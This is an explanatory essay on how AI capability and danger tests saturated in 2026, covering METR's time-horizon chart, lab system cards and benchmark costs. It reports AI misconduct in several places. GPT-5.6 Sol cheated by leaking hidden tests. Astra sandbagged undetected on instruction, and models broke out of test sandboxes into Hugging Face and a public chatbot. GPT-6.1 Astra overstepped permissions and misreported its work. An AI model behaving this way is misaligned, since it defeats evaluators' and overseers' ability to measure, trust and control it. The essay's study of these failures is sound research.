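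A single result can also change the estimate a lot. On these twelve tasks alone, ten successes imply a horizon of about 51 hours, eleven imply about 128 hours, and twelve set no upper limit. METR's real estimates are less fragile because shorter tasks help to fix the shape of the curve, but those tasks provide little information about a model that solves nearly all of them.

Repeating the attempts does not help much either. Six attempts at each of twelve tasks give 72 results, but if a model always passes some tasks and always fails others, as GPT-5 often did, those results provide little more information than one attempt at each task.

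### January to June 2026

METR knew about this problem and enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026. The number of tasks of at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. The larger set made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more precise. Its estimated horizon was 4.8 hours on the old set, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 21 hours, and 5.3 hours on the new set, with an interval from 2.8 to 12 hours.

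But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26, partly because paying experts for days of work is expensive. The new tasks also changed earlier estimates, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55%, lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, and shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR noted that the new trend was within the old one's margin of error, and thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. An apparent speed-up of this size can therefore come from the choice of tasks.

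METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. At one doubling every 131 days, that range spans about 16 months of progress. Lee explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence for an upper bound. The estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and many people took the jump as a sign of acceleration, but METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". In March METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published estimates.

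Some METR staff already doubted that new tasks could keep up with agents' progress. In March, one of them wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year. By then, agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than people would have expected from the agents' measured horizons.

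On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Its page listed three recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, without estimates.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or more than 270

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic harness. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

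| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

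How METR scored cheating changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, because the cheating affected long tasks, where METR had so few results. On an ordinary benchmark, the same choice might move the result by ten or fifteen percentage points. Even if METR had detected every instance of cheating, it would still have had to guess whether the model could have done those tasks honestly.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well have been right, but a trend is weak evidence for ruling out a sudden jump, which is the purpose of an upper bound. OpenAI had the right to review the post before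 publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Would a stricter success rate have helped?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objected in May that models had exhausted METR's tasks only at a 50% success rate, which is a low bar for useful work. He argued that the same tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95%.

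With the illustrative slope of 0.6, a model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over 3 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. If horizons double every 131 days, switching to the 80% horizon would keep the chart usable for only about ten more months.

Stricter success rates are harder to measure. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be only about 5 minutes. METR says that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that any broken tasks would heavily affect the result. For example, if the scoring marked correct work as wrong on 2% of short tasks, no model could reach 99% on them without cheating.

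The right success rate also depends on what the measurement is for. A business that wants to hand over work without checking it needs a high rate. For an upper bound on how dangerous a model could be, even 50% may be too strict, because an attacker can try a task several times and needs only one success.

### The update of November 2026

METR released a new version of the chart on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and added in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update focuses on abilities that matter for automating AI research, a subject METR had also studied inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

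The new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks directly address the shortage, but they also make the chart depend more on estimates of human time, since few people will spend weeks on a test task.

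According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI is still improving exponentially at tasks whose results a program can check, such as coding.

Models did much worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs for usefulness. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful, but press accounts differ, so "none" may be too strong. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

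This difference may come from how labs train their models. They rely partly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but less well when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Models may therefore improve faster on the tasks that are easiest to turn into benchmarks than on other tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

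Two judgment tasks are too few to measure how far behind models are, and people disagree about what makes a philosophical argument good. But the results are a reason not to treat the time horizon as a forecast of when AI could run a research program by itself. Designing evaluations is also still difficult for models, so benchmark makers can't yet hand that part of their work to them.

### Unrealistic tasks and unusual testers

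Nathan Witkin argues, more basically, in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. One reason is that the tasks are contrived, a point Witkin supports with METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program must be able to score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No task involves cooperating or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

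METR agrees with much of this. It says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real economic work, and that agents did worse on the messier ones in its original study. In follow-up research, agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR also wrote in a 2025 post that AI capabilities were growing very fast in some sense, but that it was unclear how this growth translated into real-world impact. The dispute is therefore mainly about how useful the chart is given these limits, and Witkin's "almost nothing" goes too far. A long rise on a consistent set of tasks is good evidence that agents are getting better at clearly specified software work, even if it doesn't show when they will replace programmers.

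Witkin's other main objection is that the people who set the times were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Most of those METR hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are not typical workers. METR thinks its times are probably too long for professionals who know their project well.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too. Correcting the error would cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 6 but leave the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would also change the trend. This is a bigger concern for the newest models, because their ratings depend on long tasks whose times METR mostly estimated. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the chart's authors has published a reply explaining why the central findings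 withstand the methodological criticism.

Because the test has few tasks at some lengths, a lab could also raise its model's horizon without making it much better at other software work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an early version had only six samples between 2 and 4 hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests. METR's largest source of tasks, a collection called HCAST, has public descriptions of its tasks, so a lab could train its model on such contests.

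*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested a different assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The study estimated this relationship using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumed. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

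GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that rise was in the flat region, so it probably took less improvement than a tenfold gain would today. Hours are a more meaningful unit than percentage points, but multiplying the horizon by the same amount doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability.

### A comparison with work inside the labs

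If benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work, horizons should be shorter on real work. Ramez Naam checked this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google. Naam concluded that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete inside these companies. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicted, so the gap was growing.

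The comparison is with an extrapolation that forecasters made, partly by using the Epoch Capabilities Index, because METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably. Some of the gap may come from an error in that forecast rather than in METR's original chart. Another part comes from how human time is defined. If a METR task takes a newcomer 12 hours, a researcher who knows the project might need only 4, so the same work would count as 12 hours on METR's scale and 4 on OpenAI's.

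The choice of 80% also matters a great deal for the claim about growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two lengths of research task:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Curves like METR's, drawn through the middle of each range, put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, fairly close to METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough, especially at 80%, because they depend on extending the curves to tasks much shorter than the ones in the table. But they suggest that agents inside OpenAI became able to do longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

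The internal data may understate progress, because researchers decide which tasks to give to agents and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic, which had not published figures in the same detail. Even so, Naam makes a persuasive case for the main conclusion that the horizon measured on tasks a program can grade is much longer than the horizon on everyday research. Naam credits METR with recognizing this problem and working to correct it.

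## What did labs do when their tests for dangerous abilities ran out?

METR could leave a model off its chart when its tasks no longer gave a good estimate. A lab still has to decide whether to release a model, and in 2026 the labs' tests for dangerous abilities were running out too. The labs' system cards, the safety reports published with new models, describe what they used in place of the missing evidence.

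### Claude Opus 4.6: a survey of 16 employees

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One threshold in the company's safety framework was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports the results of the tests Anthropic had built to rule out this ability.

Opus 4.6 passed most of these tests. One task is to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with the usual harness and 427 times faster with an experimental one. On a set of scaled-down research projects, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the model having reached the threshold, and it scored 0.61. It did not pass the hardest version of a forecasting task or handle the complex programs in a compiler task.

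Oddly, Opus 4.6 narrowly failed an easier test, a set of 45 of the longer SWE-bench Verified tasks that Anthropic used as a checkpoint below the threshold. It solved 21.2 of them on average, and the checkpoint required half. Flawed tasks may be the reason, since OpenAI's audit found many among the tasks that a strong model kept failing.

Anthropic no longer had a test that could rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees. It asked them whether better tools and a better harness could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. According to the system card, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.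 The card gives the final result as 0 of 16.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. One of the five never answered the question directly. The lowest available answer, "unlikely", meant any chance below 50%, so all 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. The wording may also have encouraged low answers, because the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers suggested danger, although some of the other eleven may have misread the threshold too.

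METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it reached this view partly because of its own tests and partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use when it released the model.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under its existing safeguards and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. In the report, which METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic argues, among other things, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic's framework required a written case of this kind for any model that crossed the research threshold, along with a security standard that Opus 4.6 already met. A wrong answer from the survey would therefore have affected the model's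 classification more than its safeguards.

Anthropic had no formal threshold for cybersecurity abilities, so saturating the tests had no automatic consequence. With 30 attempts at each task, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Anthropic concluded that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress in cybersecurity, and said it would invest in harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse.

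### GPT-5.3-Codex: passing every test without proving the danger

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company looked at past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm, found that each had required the same three skills, and chose a test for each. The first test used professional-level hacking contests. The second, CVE-Bench, measured how consistently a model could exploit flaws in web applications. In the third, the model had to carry out an attack across a simulated network.

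GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, but OpenAI considers passing necessary but not sufficient for High ability. The contests test isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated network has no defenders to notice an intruder. The results therefore couldn't show that the model had reached the High threshold, but OpenAI no longer had grounds to say it hadn't. OpenAI treated the model as High and released it with the matching safeguards.

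The change from the previous model was small on at least two of the tests. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the contests and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench tasks three times each, so if it tested both models in the same way, the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. The textbook formula gives a standard error of 4.5 points for that gap. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, so chance may have partly determined which model reached High. That is tolerable when the only consequence is extra caution, but a gap this small would be a poor basis for calling one model dangerous and the other safe.

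Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex on X as the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. OpenAI was more cautious in its own post, where it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks. In March, OpenAI extended the safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

### GPT-6 Astra: evidence that a danger exists

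A model reaches the next level up, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a single high-level instruction. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

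Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench was not enough to justify this. The test covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gives the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it. Even a perfect score earned as intended would show only that a model can exploit flaws that others have already found. Some of Astra's successes were also misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then broke in using a different one it remembered from the following year.

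OpenAI's newer version of the test uses 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra completed attacks in this version much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attacks.

The most direct evidence came from unscored experiments. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to break in. The experts supervised for safety but couldn't offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts noticed their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defenses. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. In a similar experiment, it started from an ordinary user account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

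Succeeding in these experiments is very close to carrying out the dangerous act itself, so the results need little interpretation. It's less clear that two targets count as "many" critical systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results may differ because OpenAI tried harder to get the best out of the model, or because the two companies meant different things by "hardened". Either way, OpenAI chose the more cautious classification.

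Because of the classification, OpenAI in August stopped internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It had also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in which other OpenAI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's pause with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

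OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with stronger safeguards, and at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities. By then, OpenAI had retired two of the three tests it had used to rate GPT-5.3-Codex High seven months earlier. Both retired tests, CVE-Bench and the hacking contests, were saturated.

### Tests for biological weapons

Biological tests are in a mixed state. Those for the lower danger, a model that helps a novice make a known threat, are mostly saturated or close to it. OpenAI used four with GPT-6 Astra, and set most of the thresholds at about the score that the top fifth of experts reach:

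| What the test covers | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing errors in published lab procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that refuses might have been able to answer correctly. On the third test, which has 60 questions, Astra got 38 right and refused 16, so whether it passes depends on how refusals are counted. As labs train models to refuse more, such tests will become less useful for measuring the models' knowledge. OpenAI treated Astra as High, as it had earlier models, and is considering retiring the last two tests in the table.

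Tests for the higher danger, a model that helps an expert create a new threat, aren't yet saturated. OpenAI now uses four, in which a model has to predict the results of real laboratory experiments, mostly unpublished ones. Astra didn't reach the threshold on any of them. On the one test OpenAI kept from its earlier set, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, against a threshold of 0.6, so this skill doesn't seem to rise automatically with general ability.

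The meaning of the thresholds is much less clear. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. The experiments are also deliberately some distance from anything dangerous. OpenAI argues that a model that does badly on these simpler problems is unlikely to be able to design a threat. This is a reasonable way to rule out a danger, but only if the model is trying. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, the model could do so without its monitors noticing.

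Anthropic's biological tests for Opus 4.6 showed a similar split. The model scored 48% on a set of virology questions, where experts average 22%, and was the first Claude model to pass the lower limit on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Anthropic relied more on uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. In one, 20 biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to plan new kinds of biological work. Those with access to a Claude model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not consider any plan both highly creative and likely to succeed. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its next biological threshold, but admitted that the case was less clear than it would like.

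### GPT-6.1 Astra: tests that stopped a release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model after internal tests of alignment, or how well a model's actions match what people want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

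Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users a false account of its work. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a hard task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

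These tests could still distinguish between models because they measured behavior, which doesn't always improve with ability. Stronger models usually score higher on a hacking test, so scores eventually approach the maximum. On an alignment test, scores can fall, because a model that is more persistent in finishing its task may be more likely to ignore a restriction that blocks it. Models can also behave very differently from one another. In an earlier OpenAI test built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra never did.

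The decision also didn't depend on an upper bound. To block a release, OpenAI needed to see the model misbehave, and a failed test is fairly direct evidence of that. Approving a release is harder, because good behavior in a test may not carry over to real use. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, but warned in the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable. The warning was justified, because Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

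The tests may not have been the only reason for the decision. On September 25, OpenAI had disclosed that another model in training had bypassed its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and that the company had stopped training its most powerful models until it had better precautions. Releasing a model with known problems of the same kind would have been difficult that week, whatever its exact scores. Even so, this is a clear case of a lab giving up a planned release because of test results.

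### Comparing the four substitutes

When tests for dangerous abilities ran out, the labs assumed that the model was dangerous, asked their staff, built harder tests or changed the threshold.

Assuming that a model has crossed a threshold is the safest of these responses, because a mistake leads to too much protection. It also takes no time, which matters when a better test would take months to build. But it works well only while the required safeguards are ready and affordable. OpenAI could start selling GPT-5.3-Codex on the day it classified the model as High. At the Critical level, OpenAI had to hold back both development and release, and a lab under more commercial pressure might look harder for reasons to say that a model is below the threshold. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

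A lab can also run out of thresholds. OpenAI's framework has no cybersecurity level above Critical, so a better hacking score can't trigger further steps for Astra's successors. The decision then depends on whether the safeguards work, and tests of safeguards have limits too. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI has other protections, including monitors that can block an answer, so the real risk should be lower. Some safeguard tests are already saturated. Astra scored 99.99% on one that measures whether a model follows its developer's rules when a user tries to override them.

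The best argument for asking staff is that Anthropic's threshold was about its own jobs, and few people know those jobs better than those who do them. The survey also found weaknesses in the model that the automated tests had missed, such as trouble revising a plan after learning something new. The survey's main flaw is that respondents work for the company that wants to release the model. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%, which would make the survey more precise but wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

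Harder internal tests gave the strongest evidence in any of these cases, because OpenAI could use unreported flaws and real products. But outsiders can't check most of this work, and private tests can be as flawed as public ones. OpenAI retired a biological test in which a model had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The test was supposed to hide the fact that only one would, but the label "single_true" in its settings revealed this to some versions of Astra. With that information, a model could score 20% by guessing, against a threshold of 30%. New tests may not last long either. For Astra's release, OpenAI added SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of it within four attempts.

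Changing a threshold is the hardest response to defend, though it can be right. In another uplift study, Anthropic asked experts to write a laboratory procedure with Claude's help and counted the critical mistakes, out of a possible 18. It had planned to treat an average below 4.5 as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, because a procedure with several critical mistakes would probably not work. That reason is sensible, and the change didn't affect the decision, because the group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, above both thresholds. But future models can now give more help before they trigger a warning, and Anthropic made the change itself while it had a model to release.

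The same study shows that a threshold helps little if the test keeps changing. The groups averaged 8.4 mistakes with Claude Opus 4 and two days to work, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and four days, and 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and three days. Groups with more time made fewer mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges that the time limits may explain some of the differences. The results can't show whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5.

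### What the frameworks rely on now

Both labs' frameworks still use capability thresholds, but test scores now determine fewer decisions. OpenAI describes most of its biological thresholds as "indicative" and combines test results with expert assessments and outside testing. An internal safety group then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI still has tests it considers useful for AI research ability, an area where Anthropic's had run out. In one, GPT-6 Astra found the cause of 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments. Each bug had taken researchers hours or days, and OpenAI placed this result below its High threshold.

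Anthropic now publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the overall danger from its models is low, and has let METR review parts of them. This lets outsiders challenge the reasoning as well as the scores. But the reviews are slow compared with how often labs release models. METR began its review of the February report on March 6 and shared the final versions with Anthropic on April 27. Its conclusions cover Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. By November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

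## Why are hard new benchmarks scarce?

The labs could have relied less on surveys and cautious assumptions in 2026 if harder tests had been ready when the old ones became saturated. Finding something that models can't do is often quick, but building a set of long, realistic tasks with a reliable grader and a human score for comparison takes much longer. Most of the cost is expert time.

### Choosing, writing and checking the tasks

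TasteVal is a useful example because Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) published many of its costs. The benchmark gives a model an AI research problem, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent writes the code. The benchmark has only eight tasks.

Each task had to meet six criteria. For example, no solution could exist online, the best possible score had to be far above what an expert would reach, and an expert had to be able to make real progress within 40 hours of computing on one chip. Few ideas meet constraints like these. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says finding ideas is also the bottleneck for its collection of unsolved mathematics problems, because each problem must be interesting and have a solution that a program can check.

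Designing and implementing a TasteVal task took about 30 hours on average, or 240 hours for all eight. Each task also went through three reviews. Reviewers compared the written plan with the six criteria, then checked trial runs by AI agents for grading errors and signs that the task was too easy. Finally, a person tried to break the task and then to solve it properly. Jaffe and Sherburn revised or discarded tasks that failed a review.

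Checking solutions requires people who know the subject well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had two groups grade solutions to real problems in METR's own code. Scores from the people who maintain the code correlated with each other at 88% to 91%, while scores from skilled contractors correlated at only 50% to 60%. A benchmark maker that can't find graders with the maintainers' level of expertise will have much noisier grades, even if it can afford many contractors.

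### Timing human experts

For TasteVal's human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 researchers who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The researchers worked under the same limits as the models, with the same AI agent writing their code.

An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, and experts were paid $119 an hour, which implies up to 77 hours of paid work per run. The table is based on the assumptions that each expert did one run and that the writers' time is worth the same hourly rate.

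| Part of TasteVal | Amount of work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and implementing tasks | 240 hours | $29,000 |
| Expert runs | 24 runs at $9,123 | $219,000 |
| Runs of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 | 42 runs at $282 | $12,000 |

The human comparison therefore cost over seven times as much as writing the tasks. Such comparisons used to be much cheaper because the tasks were shorter. *SUPER* (2024), a test of whether agents can run code from research projects, paid experts $30 to $40 an hour and usually limited them to four hours per task. All 50 solutions cost $6,580, or about $130 each. Short tasks can still be fairly cheap, even when they need specialists. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test, paid biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience $200 for each task they finished, with a five-hour limit.

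### What 3,200 expert hours would cost

The METR researcher who doubted that any benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out danger by mid-2027 also estimated the cost of extending METR's own tests. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take

50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours,

or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The researcher thought this would easily cost more than a million dollars, without counting the cost of developing the tasks.

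At two attempts per task, the total cost passes a million dollars only if each hour costs more than $312.50, well above TasteVal's rate. But many attempts fail, and METR uses only the times of people who succeed. In the study by Kwa and colleagues, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51%. At that rate, two successes take nearly four attempts, and the total time rises to about 6,240 hours.

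| Cost per hour | Two attempts per task | Two successes per task, if 51% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| $40 (SUPER's top rate) | $128,000 | $250,000 |
| $119 (TasteVal's rate) | $381,000 | $743,000 |
| $200 | $640,000 | $1.25 million |
| $313 | $1.0 million | $1.95 million |

With this many failures, the total passes a million dollars at about $160 an hour. Counting failed attempts as taking as long as successful ones probably overstates the cost, because some people give up early. But the total leaves out recruitment, management and computing, and people may fail more often on 32-hour tasks than on METR's shorter ones. A million dollars seems a reasonable estimate, though "easily" is too strong. That is $20,000 per task, compared with about $27,000 for TasteVal's expert runs.

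GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 graduate-level science questions, cost around $100,000, or about $220 per question. The total shocked many academics at the time.

### Running the models and checking for cheating

METR needs about 1,000 runs to test a single model. These should take about a day, but testing usually takes at least one to two weeks because METR's software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people have to review the runs that look like cheating. Unreleased models need special access arrangements. For an open-weight model, METR has to find a provider that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because some of the tasks are private.

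Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for cheating in every TasteVal run and confirmed each flagged result by hand. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the current leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn think careful design of the tasks and instructions partly explains the low rate, so work on a task before release can reduce the checking needed later.

Longer tasks also make benchmarks more expensive to run. Many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is too little for a serious attempt at work that would take a person weeks, so a low score may only mean that the model reached the spending limit.

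### MirrorCode: partly passed before release

MirrorCode is an attempt to build much longer tasks. Epoch AI developed it with METR, which also funded the project, and Rein (2026) announced the first results in *MirrorCode* on April 10. METR needed longer tasks because the set it had enlarged in January was already nearly saturated, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

In a MirrorCode task, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run. This design saves a lot of work because the programs already exist and their output serves as the answer key. Tasks can also vary widely in difficulty, from tiny utilities to some of the largest programs ever written.

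Building the grader still took considerable care. Epoch AI runs hundreds to thousands of tests on each program, and a model passes only if its output exactly matches the original program's output on all of them. An average of 34% of the tests are hidden from the model, so it can't pass by storing the expected answers. Grading runs on a separate system without the original program, so the model can't simply call it. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current setup.

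Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's main engineer, had expected the benchmark to be very hard. But by the time he discussed it on Epoch AI's podcast, before the full release, models could already do many of the tasks he had created early in the project. Epoch AI's leaderboard now leaves out the smallest programs.

MirrorCode was not fully saturated when it launched in June. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed the most complex tasks. But Epoch AI warns that models have probably seen the original programs' code in training, which may raise their scores.

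The developers also avoided the most expensive step by guessing how long people would take instead of paying them to do the tasks. Epoch AI estimates on its *MirrorCode* page that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251 and passed all but one of 2,001 tests. At $119 an hour and 40 hours a week, paying one engineer to do this would cost between $9,500 and $81,000, and MirrorCode has 25 programs. Without that spending, the result shows that the model can do a large project but gives little information about its exact time horizon. A METR employee also said that the MirrorCode tasks had turned out not to be very representative of the tasks already in METR's set.

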